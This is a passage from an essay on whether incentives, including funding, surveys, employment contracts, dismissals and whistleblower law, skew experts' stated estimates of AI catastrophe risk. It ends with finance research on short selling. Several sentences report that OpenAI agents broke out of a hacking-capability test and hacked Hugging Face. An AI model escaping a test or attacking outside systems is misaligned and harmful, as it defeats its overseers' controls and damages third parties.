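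Laboratory evidence on whether readers would use the rates if they had them is discouraging. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) had some participants decide whether to reveal a piece of information and others judge what it was. Participants tended to reveal favourable information and withhold unfavourable information. Many of the judges were not suspicious enough of the silence unless they got repeated feedback. In a 2015 draft, Jin, Luca and Martin reported that telling the judges how often people disclosed each quality score improved their judgments, though they were more cautious in a 2018 revision about how easily the naivety goes away.

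Policy analysts have a harder task than participants in an experiment, though they may well be more careful. Nobody gives them the disclosure rates, and questions about catastrophe by 2100 provide no feedback for decades. A journalist who quotes a survey's median without adjusting it doesn't lose money, as the dealer would. If readers do adjust, each using a private guess at the rates, they no longer share a common figure. Some may also adjust a figure that the survey's organisers have already weighted.

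In a more modest version of the view, readers need to know only the direction of the error, so that they can treat a published figure as a minimum. That would be useful, but for AI surveys even the direction is in doubt. People with ties to Effective Altruism joined the forecasting panel in disproportionate numbers, and safety researchers are probably more willing than others to answer the researcher survey. Suppose that in the company of 100, 60% of the concerned staff spoke and only 20% of the others did. A reader who assumed the reverse would "correct" the apparent 75% to 90%, when the true figure is still 50%.

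## The view that pessimism is the cheaper opinion

In November 2025 David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, blamed Americans' distrust of the technology on a "Doomer Industrial Complex", a network of groups that rich donors pay to spread fear. Roytburg (2025) reports in *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike* that Sacks was drawing on the work of Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher who has spent years mapping organisations that warn about AI.

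Sacks was talking about the public, but some of the same donors also pay experts who study the risk. If money and attention go to people who call AI dangerous, experts gain more from voicing alarm than from offering reassurance. Published judgments would then overstate how worried experts are, rather than understate it.

### Who works on AI risk

People who think AI could end in disaster have a good reason to make preventing it their job, while people who find the idea silly work on something else and may never estimate the risk. A journalist who wants an expert on AI catastrophe will call someone from the first group. Published estimates can therefore be too high even if everyone says what they believe.

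AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* makes a similar argument about predictions of when human-level AI will arrive. It calls experts "optimistic" if they expect it soon, whether or not they expect it to be safe. Researchers who work on human-level AI expected it about two decades earlier than other AI researchers did, perhaps because people who think it is close are keener to work on it. AI Impacts concedes that these researchers may also know more. Sorting people into groups this way biases the overall picture only if some groups speak more than others, and they do. Of 41 public predictions made since 2000, 29 came from AI researchers of one kind or another.

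Critics on online forums about AI risk have extended the idea from people to arguments. They say a small, clever group has spent years finding reasons to worry about AI, and nobody has spent as long looking for reasons not to. A sceptic who isn't convinced by the case usually has only a half-formed objection, which a full-time researcher can easily rebut, though a few years' work might have made it a good one. The critics compare this to religious apologetics, where full-time defenders outnumber full-time opponents, so a newcomer who weighs the published arguments will find the defenders ahead whether or not they are right. One reply is that the debate is old enough for most of the important objections to have been raised. That seems plausible for simple objections, but less so for any that would take years to develop.

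The same career choices also make the rest of the profession look calmer. Imagine 1,000 AI experts, of whom 200 are pessimists. Half of the pessimists go into safety research, along with 5% of the optimists. Safety research then has 100 pessimists and 40 optimists, so it is 71% pessimists. Only 100 of the other 860 experts, or 12%, are pessimists, compared with 20% of the whole group. Surveying only safety researchers would therefore greatly overstate the share of pessimists, while excluding them as biased would understate it. A panel of general forecasters would also understate it if those who came to fear AI have left to work on it.

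### Pressure to give a high number

Some forum critics also think that safety circles reward high estimates. They notice that people often become more worried after moving to the San Francisco Bay Area, where many safety organisations are based. One forecaster, who put the chance of catastrophe at about 10%, described feeling pressure to accept a popular rebuttal to an argument for lower estimates instead of giving both some weight.

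Newcomers to the Bay Area, however, meet new arguments as well as new friends, and either could change their minds. Someone whose friends have talked her into a belief holds that belief, so she isn't misreporting her view. Despite its flaws, Bensinger's survey is some evidence against the idea that people in these circles publicly exaggerate their pessimism, because its anonymous answers were more pessimistic than most signed ones.

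Readers who discount estimates for bias can give researchers another incentive to exaggerate. If outsiders routinely halve the estimates of Bay Area researchers, a researcher who believes the risk is 30% can say 60% so that outsiders settle on 30%. A participant in the forum discussion agreed that this incentive could exist but saw no sign of anyone acting on it.

### Money and attention

Weiss-Blatt calculates that a small circle of donors has put more than $1 billion into studying or reducing the risk that AI destroys humanity. The largest donor is Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Weiss-Blatt concludes that concern about AI catastrophe is not a grassroots movement but "a top down one". In *The AI Doc's Falsehoods And False Balance*, a review of a documentary about AI, Weiss-Blatt (2026) complains that the film gives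 too much authority to "people most invested in flooding the zone with AI panic". One interviewee's organisation had received $500,000 from another safety group, partly for "messaging cohesion" among people worried about extinction.

A researcher on such a grant who decided that the risk was negligible would be arguing against the need for her own job. The usual reply is that nobody goes into safety research to get rich, because building AI pays better. Anthropic was earning revenue at a rate of $65 billion a year in August 2026, according to *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* (Kahn, 2026). At that rate, it certainly took in more in a week than all the donations Weiss-Blatt counted, though company revenue is only a rough guide to what an engineer could earn.

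This reply applies better to engineers than to campaigners or policy analysts. An engineer who stops believing in the risk can probably move to a better-paid job building AI, but the others may have no such alternative. The pay gap is also better evidence of why people enter the field than of what they say once they depend on it.

Moskovitz's foundation has paid for scepticism too. In 2023 it held a contest, described in Schukraft's *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, for essays that might change its views on AI. Six winners received a total of $225,000, and most of them argued that the danger was smaller or advanced AI further off than the foundation supposed. One estimated a chance of under 1% that an AI system would by default learn to feign good behaviour. The contest is limited evidence, because the foundation had asked to be challenged, the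 judges did not endorse every conclusion, and a single prize of up to $50,000 cannot support a career. The foundation's support for the Forecasting Research Institute is better evidence because it lasted longer. The foundation recommended grants of $6.3 million over three years for the institute's research and later added a $75,000 prize for a forecasting tournament whose results it called "the best recent challenge to our AI worldview".

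Doubt about the focus on AI did not stop Alexander Berger from becoming chief executive of Coefficient Giving. He was "a bit skeptical" of it when he joined, according to Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*. But Berger had come to research global health, so his job didn't depend on believing in AI risk.

Critics also suspect that donors influence how researchers measure expert opinion. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* notes that Open Philanthropy partly funded AI Impacts, which ran the 2023 researcher survey. It also reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of a leading association of AI researchers, declined to answer the survey because he thought many questions took a "doomer" perspective. Katja Grace, who helped lead the survey, replied that she had written one of the best accounts of the arguments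 against expecting extinction.

Alarm can attract an audience as well as donors. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026) reports that a video by YouTube creator Drew Spartz about an Anthropic experiment first drew few views. Spartz then replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", a detail from deep in the research paper, and the video reached 10 million views. But frightening titles don't always draw viewers. ControlAI, a British campaign group, got about 8,000 views for all the videos on its own channel in 2025 and 2026, while one video it paid an established creator to make got 1.6 million.

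Spartz is a video maker, but experts can win attention in the same way. A researcher who resigned from Anthropic in February 2026 and warned that "the world is in peril" drew more than 13 million views, according to UnHerd. As a result, the experts whom the public hears could be more pessimistic than the profession as a whole. But the prospect of attention gives experts little reason to exaggerate in an anonymised survey, where nobody gets credit for an answer.

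### Warnings as lobbying or advertising

AI companies may also profit from warnings. In October 2025 Sacks accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Regulatory capture means that an industry bends regulation to its own benefit. Sacks claims that Anthropic frightens governments into passing rules that large companies can afford to follow but start-ups can't. After Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed audits and compulsory risk assessments in November 2026, Sacks repeated the charge, calling them "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" (quoted in VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*).

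People who want AI regulation can share the suspicion. In *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, Noah (2026) calls Trump a fool for saying no regulation is needed, but doesn't want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI.

According to Kahn, Amodei answers that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow down the leading companies and help smaller ones. Many of the rules it has supported exempt companies with low revenue or low spending on training, or apply only to the most advanced models. Sacks thinks the burden would still fall on businesses that build small custom models. Even if Sacks is right about who would benefit, Amodei could be sincere. Sacks has allowed for this. He suggested in March 2026 that Anthropic's motives might be ideological, according to MRC Free Speech America (2026).

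A company that believes its own warnings should be willing to slow down even if it gets no new rules in exchange. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Sacks told both companies to do this. Anthropic has since slowed down slightly. Amodei said that it had postponed releases and delayed the first stage of training its next model by six weeks. These delays are a real disadvantage in a race between companies, though a modest one next to the dangers Amodei describes.

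Other critics think AI companies warn of extinction to avoid regulation. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, argues that tobacco companies fought regulation by casting doubt on evidence of harm, whereas the AI industry "floods the zone with potential future risks". On this view, talk of extinction makes discrimination and deepfakes look minor and suggests that only the companies can control what they have built. As evidence, Kayser-Bril notes that Elon Musk and other executives called for a moratorium on new language models in 2023 but did not observe one. Warnings may also work as advertising, since a product that could end civilisation must be powerful. One reviewer whom Weiss-Blatt quotes thought much of the AI documentary resembled an "overlong advertisement for the technology".

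Sacks thinks warnings bring the companies stricter rules, and Kayser-Bril thinks they bring weaker ones. Both could be right about different companies or different years, but if stricter and weaker rules both count as a success for the industry, neither result can show that the warnings were a strategy. The companies' lobbying is also inconsistent. OpenAI's leaders warn about AI, while political groups that OpenAI backs accuse "doomers" of holding America back, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer.

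Executives who warn about AI risk are also criticized for it. The investor Gavin Baker blames Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei for turning the public against AI and making business harder for the industry. *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026) reports that lawmakers and White House advisers wanted AI leaders to stop talking about catastrophe. Senator Bernie Moreno complained to Amodei in a letter about "panic-inducing commentary".

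Executives have freedoms that their staff lack. Amodei can choose when to warn, what to say and which remedy to propose. VandeHei and Allen recall an Axios report that many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic thought their companies' strongest internal models could no longer be safely released. Amodei confirmed parts of that report only after it appeared. A chief executive who warns about AI in general is criticising a whole industry, but an engineer who calls the latest model unsafe is criticising her employer's product. Hundreds of employees did sign July's open letter by name, but it too was about the industry. Frequent warnings from executives therefore don't show that everyone else at the company can voice pessimism with little personal risk.

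### What optimists have paid

If pessimism were the safer opinion to voice, some experts should have suffered for being optimistic. The most serious incidents are threats and violence, but these were directed at people who build AI, whatever they think of its risks. According to Weiss-Blatt, OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices in November 2025 because of reported threats by a co-founder of the activist group Stop AI, and told staff not to wear its logo. Somebody later threw a Molotov cocktail at the home of Sam Altman, who is among the executives who have warned about AI's risks. Such incidents could still make an engineer afraid to defend her work in public.

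Altman has also faced political criticism for sounding too relaxed. Representative Ro Khanna told Curi that chief executives like Altman wanted the world to accept "some bad things happening" in return for AI's benefits, and that nobody could trust billionaires with safety. This criticism is a reputational penalty much like Moreno's letter to Amodei, and it came in the same month.

In making their charges, neither Sacks nor Weiss-Blatt names an expert who lost a job, a grant or a contract for calling AI safe. This is only weak evidence that such losses don't happen, because a foundation that turns down a sceptic may never explain why, and a sceptic who expects a refusal may not apply. Pessimists who never apply to AI companies are just as hard to count.

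### Opposite biases in different groups

Some participants in the forum debates suggest that both sides are right about different people. An academic or a government adviser wants to seem sensible to colleagues who find talk of extinction strange, so she has reason to give a low estimate. Someone at a safety organisation has an audience that already worries about AI and may think better of her for giving a high estimate. The groups do give different answers. Leaders in the safety field who took part in a February 2026 survey gave a median of 25% for extinction or permanent loss of human control this century, while the median in the 2023 researcher survey was 5%. The gap doesn't show which group, if either, is misreporting its beliefs.

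People in safety circles may also face pressure in both directions. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who criticises the company, told the newspaper that many people in the safety movement risk being "too cozy with AI companies" to propose measures that would really hurt those companies. But someone can be reluctant to propose such measures and still give a very high estimate of the risk.

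The example of the 1,000 imaginary experts illustrates how opposite biases affect a survey. Suppose 20% of optimists respond, wherever they work. Among pessimists, 40% respond if they work in safety research, where their view is welcome, and 10% respond if they work elsewhere.

| Group | Pessimists who answer | Optimists who answer | Apparent share of pessimists | True share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
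| Safety researchers | 40 of 100 | 8 of 40 | 83% | 71% |
| Other experts | 10 of 100 | 152 of 760 | 6% | 12% |
| Everyone | 50 of 200 | 160 of 800 | 24% | 20% |

The overall figure is nearly right because the two errors mostly cancel. A survey that reached only the other experts would miss about half of the pessimists' true share, and one that reached only safety researchers would exaggerate it. If the organisers noticed that safety researchers make up 23% of respondents but only 14% of the field, and weighted the answers to match, their estimate would fall from 24% to 17%, because pessimists outside safety research would still be silent.

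## What it costs employees of AI companies to voice concern

The example of the 1,000 experts assumes that pessimists outside safety research keep quiet. Employees of AI companies have given reasons for keeping quiet, including the contracts they signed, the shares they hold and the fear of losing their jobs. Such reasons distort the overall picture only if they discourage one side from speaking more than the other, so it matters whether an employee who called a model safe would have run the same risk as one who called it dangerous.

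### Contracts

Two kinds of contract limit what staff can say. Confidentiality agreements (NDAs) cover both good and bad news, while non-disparagement agreements forbid only criticism of the company.

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked some departing employees to sign an exit agreement that limited what they could say. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes a report by the news site Vox, which said that the agreement barred them from criticising OpenAI for the rest of their lives and from admitting that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign risked losing their vested equity, meaning shares or share-like rights they had already earned.

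Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign OpenAI's non-disparagement agreement because he wanted to be free to criticise the company later, though he didn't yet know what he would want to say. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) puts the equity he risked at nearly $2 million. In a forum discussion that simeon_c started about compensating him, Kokotajlo said the equity would have made up at least 85% or so of his family's net worth.

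Suppose another employee with $2 million in vested equity signed, and thought there was a 5% chance that OpenAI would cancel the equity if she criticised the company in public. Her expected cost of criticising it would be $100,000, while praising it would cost her nothing. The threat could deter her even if the company never carried it out. Sam Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. That may well be true, but it would not have reassured her much at the time.

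Altman also said that he had not known about the provision. Gizmodo reported that documents leaked to Vox suggested otherwise, because he and other senior executives had signed papers that put former employees' equity at risk. OpenAI backed down within a week of Vox's first report. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024), it told former employees that it had not cancelled any vested equity and would not do so, whether or not they had signed. By that promise, Kokotajlo would keep his shares even though he had refused to sign. OpenAI also took the clause out of its exit papers and released former employees from it, "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual". In a mutual agreement, the company also promises not to criticise the employee. Such agreements seem more likely after a difficult departure, so the people whom OpenAI didn't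 release may include some who have much to criticise.

The secrecy of OpenAI's non-disparagement agreement did separate damage, because former employees who signed it could not tell readers that they had given up the right to criticise the company. Readers who knew this could have discounted their silence. One participant in the discussion about Kokotajlo thought that anyone under a secret non-disparagement agreement should be disqualified from roles in which people might take their silence about a company as a good sign.

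Anthropic had used secret agreements too. Habryka wrote in *Habryka's Shortform Feed* in 2024 that the company had offered at least one employee a significant sum to promise never to criticise it or mention the promise. An Anthropic co-founder replied that the company had included non-disparagement terms by default in severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the US, but had never tied them to vested equity. The co-founder said that Anthropic was removing the terms, that people who had signed them could say so, and that it would not enforce past agreements against anyone who raised concerns about safety.

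The co-founder described some of the old agreements as "unclear" about secrecy. A former employee who left in mid-2022 replied that theirs had been very explicit. Another, who left in June 2023, was never offered such an agreement, so the practice was not universal. The exception for safety is also ambiguous. A former employee who thinks Anthropic's leaders are untrustworthy might regard saying so as raising a safety concern, while the company might regard it as an ordinary insult. She would have to guess which interpretation would prevail. Anthropic did, however, release the employee who left in 2022 from the whole agreement.

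A company can impose such terms without planning to hide the dangers of AI. A start-up founder in the same discussion had received two severance templates, one from a leading investor and one from a leading law firm, and both contained a non-disparagement clause and a secrecy clause. The founder argued that companies want these clauses because dismissed employees may tell their side in public, while the employer can't easily answer without creating legal trouble for itself. Employees who refuse to sign usually give up a few weeks' or months' extra pay, far less than OpenAI's employees stood to lose. That makes the clauses less sinister and easier to refuse, but an employee who signs one still can't publicly criticize the company.

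The Washington Post reported on 3 November 2026 that staff at DeepMind, Google's AI lab, were protesting against a lifetime ban on criticising the company. Many had signed it as a condition of getting the job, according to Wilkins (2026), in *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth*. Unlike OpenAI's agreement, which applied to departing employees, the ban covers people who still work at the company. Dozens of employees joined an internal discussion of the ban, and some compared it to George Orwell's *1984*.

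According to The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks*, Google said it doesn't plan to enforce the clause after people leave and has "always encouraged an open dialogue about safety and responsibility". It has started dropping the clause from new contracts but has not changed the old ones. An anonymous employee concluded that a clause nobody can enforce exists "to basically intimidate people".

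Before Google gave this answer, Sofia Liguori had already defied the clause by publicly attacking Google's military contracts after she resigned as a DeepMind research engineer in October 2026. She told Breese (2026), in *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza*, that she had always been prepared to lose her job over her activism, but that being sued by one of the world's most valuable companies was "different". In an interview in Ette Media's *'Public still unaware of Google’s complicity'* (2026), she urged other employees to distinguish the real limits on their speech from the ones they perceive. If these differ, Google's promise may change behaviour even if Google never intended to sue anyone. But the promise covers only people who have left, so a current employee who wants to criticise Google must still consider the clause in her contract and the risk to her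 job.

Some current employees still speak out. Fortune (2026) reported that when Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its AI, DeepMind research scientist Alex Turner wrote on X that he had spent two months trying to prevent the agreement. The clause may not have applied to Turner, since the protest over it came from the London lab.

These clauses forbid criticism of an employer, which isn't the same as pessimism about AI. A DeepMind engineer who tells a survey that AI has a 20% chance of causing human extinction hasn't criticized Google, whereas one who publicly mocks Google's safety rules as timid has, even though she may be an optimist about AI. The contracts therefore probably distort surveys much less than they distort what the public hears about a particular company's conduct. However, nervous staff may not make this distinction. The AI researcher Andreas Kirsch, in a post that Ette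 Media reproduced, wrote that staff were scared to speak about AI safety at all because their contracts prohibit public criticism.

Confidentiality agreements are harder to classify. On paper they cover good and bad news alike. One participant in the discussion about Kokotajlo had signed three with OpenAI (for a month's work, an event and a talk), which left people free to discuss anything they had learned elsewhere, and thought them entirely reasonable. Habryka replied that full-time staff seemed to sign much broader ones, and that people who are unsure what an agreement covers tend to avoid the subject. That would silence optimists and pessimists alike. But the company can waive confidentiality, and it has more reason to do so for a reassuring test result than for a worrying one. An employee with good news can often wait for her employer to announce it, but to share bad news that her employer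 prefers to keep private, she has to break the agreement or find a legal exception.

Even the exceptions have been in doubt. In July 2024 insiders complained that OpenAI's agreements seemed to require staff to get permission before they took concerns to regulators. OpenAI denied that it had ever tried to prevent this, according to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*

At least one technology company has enforced such a contract, in a case outside AI safety. After Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director at Facebook, published a damaging book about the company, its owner, Meta, used an arbitration clause in her contract to bar her from promoting the book. At an event in London in late 2025, she theatrically sealed her lips whenever the conversation came near Facebook and let the other speaker answer.

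### Shares

OpenAI's 2024 promise ended the direct link between criticism and vested equity. But voicing a warning can still put an employee's equity at risk, because if she loses her job, she usually loses any equity that has not vested. While a company is private, staff can generally sell shares only when it arranges or permits a sale, so a critic may worry about being left out of the next one.

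An employee who voices concern could also lower the value of her own shares. If an engineer owns $2 million in shares and her public warning takes 1% off the company's value, she loses $20,000. Most engineers' warnings would have a far smaller effect. Strict new regulation might lower the value that much, but she would lose the same amount whether or not she had argued for it. The share price alone therefore gives her only a weak reason to hold back a particular remark. It probably does more to encourage wishful thinking about the model's safety.

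Employees also face a penalty for sharing news that is bad for business, but alarming claims about AI are not always bad for business. A statement that the company's next model could take over the work of whole professions may frighten the public and please investors. An employee can think a model is dangerously capable and expect her shares to rise sharply for the same reason. A report that the model ignores its operators' instructions would hurt business, because customers would not want to buy it.

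A stock-market listing changes these incentives in both directions. Employees usually face a lock-up first, a period of often about six months after the listing when insiders may not sell. During the lock-up, they can see the value of their shares change every day but can't cash out. Once they can sell freely, worried employees can turn their shares into cash and then have less to lose from a fall in the price.

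US law also restricts what a company may say publicly around a stock market listing, during the "quiet period". The rules are mainly meant to stop companies from promoting their shares outside the official prospectus, so if they affected individual employees at all, they would restrict enthusiasts most. In practice, a cautious legal department may tell all staff to say nothing about the business, which would quieten optimists and pessimists alike. The rules don't prohibit an engineer from holding or reporting the opinion that AI is dangerous, and separate securities rules forbid companies to obstruct staff who want to report possible violations to the regulator. But pessimists who are told only to say nothing until the listing is over may not know this.

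### Dismissal

In early October 2026, three researchers whom OpenAI had just fired published a letter to the company's safety leadership. Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang had all worked on teams concerned with safety or with making models follow human intentions. According to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), they alleged that OpenAI had used pretexts to punish them for being outspoken about safety or for working with outside researchers. Both NPR and Dent (2026), in *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*, quote their warning of a "chilling" effect on their former colleagues.

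Two of the three had helped investigate an incident in which OpenAI's agents, AI systems that work on their own for long periods, hacked the software company Hugging Face. OpenAI had let the evaluators METR and Redwood Research examine its internal records of the hack, and Korbak was their technical contact. He wrote that OpenAI told him it was firing him for how he communicated with METR but gave no details and put nothing in writing. Balesni said he was told the company no longer trusted him because he had been "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denied.

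Wang said that OpenAI had fired her for accessing an executive's email. By her account, she had once needed the inbox for her work and could not get the IT department to remove her access afterwards. She had also coined the term "pacing" for slowing AI development so that safety can catch up, and the organisers of July's open letter adopted the term.

OpenAI said that all three had broken clear policies on sensitive information more than once, and that the problems went beyond their work with the outside evaluators. It endorsed the recommendations in their letter and said it remained committed to outside evaluation. It also gave NPR an internal memo in which an unnamed research leader wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." METR declined to comment on the firings.

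Nobody outside OpenAI can tell from these statements who is right. A company would cite a reason other than dissent whether or not it had fired people for dissent. Employees who had been careless with secrets might sincerely see themselves as victims of retaliation, particularly if nobody told them which secrets. Evidence of how OpenAI handled similar breaches by other people would be more useful. If an engineer had received only a warning for sharing comparable information with an investor, or for keeping access to an inbox she no longer needed, the three would have a much stronger case. Balesni invited OpenAI to send him its specific concerns and predicted that it would not.

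The earlier case of Ryan Beiermeister is no easier to judge. OpenAI fired Beiermeister, a senior safety executive, in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a risky product launch and raising concerns about child safety. OpenAI said the firing was unrelated to her objections and was for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues cite the case as part of a pattern, though they concede that almost no one can prove it was retaliation.

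A dismissal soon after a complaint suggests that the complaint led to it, but less strongly for safety staff than for most employees. Someone whose job is to object to risky launches will have objected to one within weeks of almost any date she might be dismissed. If a company fires 2% of its staff every year for reasons unrelated to their opinions, a safety team of 100 will lose about two people a year, and both will probably have complained about something. To show that voicing concern makes dismissal more likely, researchers would have to compare the dismissal rate of staff who complained with that of similar staff who didn't. No AI company has published such figures.

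Leopold Aschenbrenner's dismissal from OpenAI in 2024 is similarly disputed. He says the company fired him for leaking after he sent its board a memo about weak cybersecurity, and that the document he was accused of leaking contained nothing secret.

A rule against mishandling information applies to optimists and pessimists alike, but pessimists may be more likely to break it. An employee who thinks something is wrong has more reason to talk to outside evaluators, copy a document or write to the board than one who thinks the model is fine. A company could therefore enforce the rule evenhandedly and still discourage mainly the employees who are worried.

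The staff who remain can't determine the company's true motive, and that may matter more to them than the motive itself. Wang thought the message to them was to avoid raising concerns or working closely with outside safety groups. An engineer who thinks there is only a 20% chance that Wang is right may still decide not to reply to METR's next email. If OpenAI did have good grounds, the engineer is making a mistake, but only fuller disclosure could correct it, and an employer that published the details of a dismissal would risk being sued by the person it had dismissed. Most US employees of AI companies also work "at will", which means the company can dismiss them at any time for any reason the law doesn't forbid. This applies equally to employees who praise the product, but those who voice concerns have more reason to think about it.

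### Standing among colleagues

Employees can suffer for voicing concern even if they keep their jobs. After the three dismissals, Wang said that people inside OpenAI were hearing vague rumours meant to discredit them. At DeepMind, Liguori asked to discuss Google's cloud contract with Israel in a team meeting, and a senior manager refused. She said that when she posted news articles about the contract in internal channels, the company deleted those containing the word "genocide" under a policy against aggressive language. Such a policy doesn't mention opinions of the contract, but the contract's defenders would seldom need the word. Liguori's complaint was about war rather than AI escaping human control, and she thinks technology that works exactly as designed is the greater danger. Managers might treat a technical safety concern quite differently.

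An Anthropic employee described a more relaxed workplace in the discussion that Habryka started. The employee would raise concerns about compliance with the company's safety policy in whichever internal chat channel seemed appropriate, usually a public one, and was "very confident" that colleagues would welcome more serious reports. The employee also found the policy in a list of internal links, and it led to an outside platform where staff could report anonymously from a private computer, even after leaving the company. Reports went by default to the executive in charge of the safety policy, but could go to the board instead.

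Other participants pointed out that the board member responsible for such reports was Daniela Amodei, whose brother Dario is the chief executive, so an employee with a complaint about him might not want to send it to her. The Anthropic employee agreed that this could be uncomfortable and offered to suggest another board member. The platform could also do little to protect someone who was the only person who could have known what the report contained. That problem is worse for serious technical concerns, which may come from a team of three, than for general unease that hundreds of people share.

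This employee's confidence is some evidence that not all company staff are suppressing their fears. But people who already trust the company are the most likely to defend it on a public forum, so the testimony doesn't show how a typical colleague feels. Still, some people who seem to have been silenced don't have much to complain about. Once free to discuss it, the former employee with the secret agreement from 2022 said that Anthropic had not acted that badly and advised readers to find out what had happened before judging.

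Outside the companies, social pressure can favour voicing concern. Habryka argued that signing a non-disclosure agreement with a major AI developer, and especially a non-disparagement agreement, should probably rule a person out of leading an AI safety organisation, though he later made an exception for narrow agreements that protect particular information. simeon_c wanted funders to give Kokotajlo money or "social reward" for refusing to sign, so that others would follow his example. Researchers who hope to move from a company into the safety movement may therefore gain standing by criticising their old employer. This fits the view that pessimism is easier to voice than optimism, but only for people who are ready to leave. Kokotajlo, however, was not seeking attention and was "a bit scared" of it.

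### What the law protects

Most American whistleblower laws protect employees who report that their employer has broken the law, which is little help to someone who fears a danger that no law yet forbids. Sayidali and colleagues give the example of the Hugging Face hack, which began when an OpenAI model broke out of a test of its hacking abilities. They write that it is unclear whether any law would have protected an employee who had foreseen the danger and told a government body.

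Three newer measures are meant for cases like hers, or at least come closer to them.

| Measure | What staff can report | Does it cover lawful dangers? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Catastrophic risks and breaches of the act itself | Yes, if the risk is of more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage | In force since January 2026 |
| EU AI Act, with the EU's Whistleblowing Directive | Breaches of EU law, including the AI Act | Only if the employer has also failed in a legal duty | Protection for reports about the AI Act since August 2026 |
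| US AI Whistleblower Protection Act | A "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, as well as breaches of law | Yes | A Senate bill since May 2025, still not law in August 2026 |

SB 53's threshold is high, but an expert's fear of human extinction easily meets it. The requirement that the expert be a covered employee is harder to meet. Transformer notes that the act defines employees more narrowly than an earlier bill that California's governor vetoed. It covers staff whose work involves assessing or managing the risk of serious safety incidents, so an engineer elsewhere in the company who notices something alarming may have to rely on older laws.

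In Europe, the legal protection for an employee who voices concern depends largely on whether she can allege a breach of the law. The AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, so an employee who reports that her company skipped an assessment is reporting a breach. If the company did the assessment competently but she thinks its conclusion was too optimistic, she is disagreeing with her employer, and the law protects her much less.

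The American bill would fit her better, because she would only have to reasonably believe that there is a danger, without naming a broken rule. Its sponsor, Senator Chuck Grassley, and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections in June 2026 as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. The amendment would also cover contractors. A broader draft, the Great American AI Act, had its own protections. But under Grassley's bill the danger still has to be "specific". A report that a certain model can bypass its safeguards would probably qualify, but a belief that AI has a 20% chance of ending in disaster this century might not. Iskander Haykel, a policy analyst who spoke to Transformer, doubted that public-health wording would clearly cover risks such as extremely persuasive AI systems.

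AI companies have been inconsistent about such laws. Anthropic openly supported SB 53, and no individual AI company openly opposed it. But The Information reported in 2026 that OpenAI, Anthropic and others had lobbied against laws containing whistleblower protections, arguing that the protections could expose trade secrets. OpenAI published its internal whistleblowing policy in October 2024. Transformer criticised the policy for sending complaints through the legal team, which would also have to defend the company against them, and OpenAI has since updated it. When the AI Whistleblower Initiative, a group founded by Koch, campaigned for other companies to publish their policies, one of them responded with a legal demand to stop.

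All these laws concern reports, usually to a manager or a public authority. They were not written for an employee who gives a journalist her estimate of the chance of catastrophe, or who gives a pessimistic answer in a survey that her manager will see. They also apply after the employee has already been punished. If the American bill had been in force in October 2026, Balesni and Korbak would have had to argue that conversations with METR, a non-profit with no official powers, counted as protected reports. A court or agency would then have had to decide what part those conversations played in their dismissals, which they and OpenAI dispute.

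## What stock markets and stock analysts show

Outsiders may never learn why OpenAI fired its three safety researchers, but financial economists who study the cost of pessimism have far better data. They can follow the share prices of thousands of companies, some easy to bet against and others nearly impossible, and regulators have several times changed the rules on short selling for some shares but not others. If Miller was right that prices run too high when pessimists can't take part, shares that are hard to sell short should do badly later, as the facts come out.

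### Shares that people disagree about

In *Differences of Opinion and the Cross-Section of Stock Returns* (2002), Diether, Malloy and Scherbina ranked US companies each month by how much analysts' earnings forecasts differed. Shares in the fifth of companies with the most disagreement then returned 9.48 percentage points a year less than shares in the fifth with the least. On Miller's account, optimists had bid up the disputed shares too far and later lost money.

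That tests only half of Miller's argument, which also needs something to keep pessimists out of the market. Boehme, Danielsen and Sorescu (2006) tested both conditions together in *Short-Sale Constraints, Differences of Opinion, and Overvaluation*. They found significant overpricing in shares that were hard to short and whose value investors disagreed about, but no systematic overpricing where either condition was missing.

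They measured disagreement by how often a share changed hands, but Doukas and colleagues point out that heavy trading can come from overconfidence instead. They also read the results differently, because hard-to-short shares did badly even when people hardly traded them. If they are right, the difficulty of shorting may matter even without much disagreement, which isn't quite what Miller predicted.

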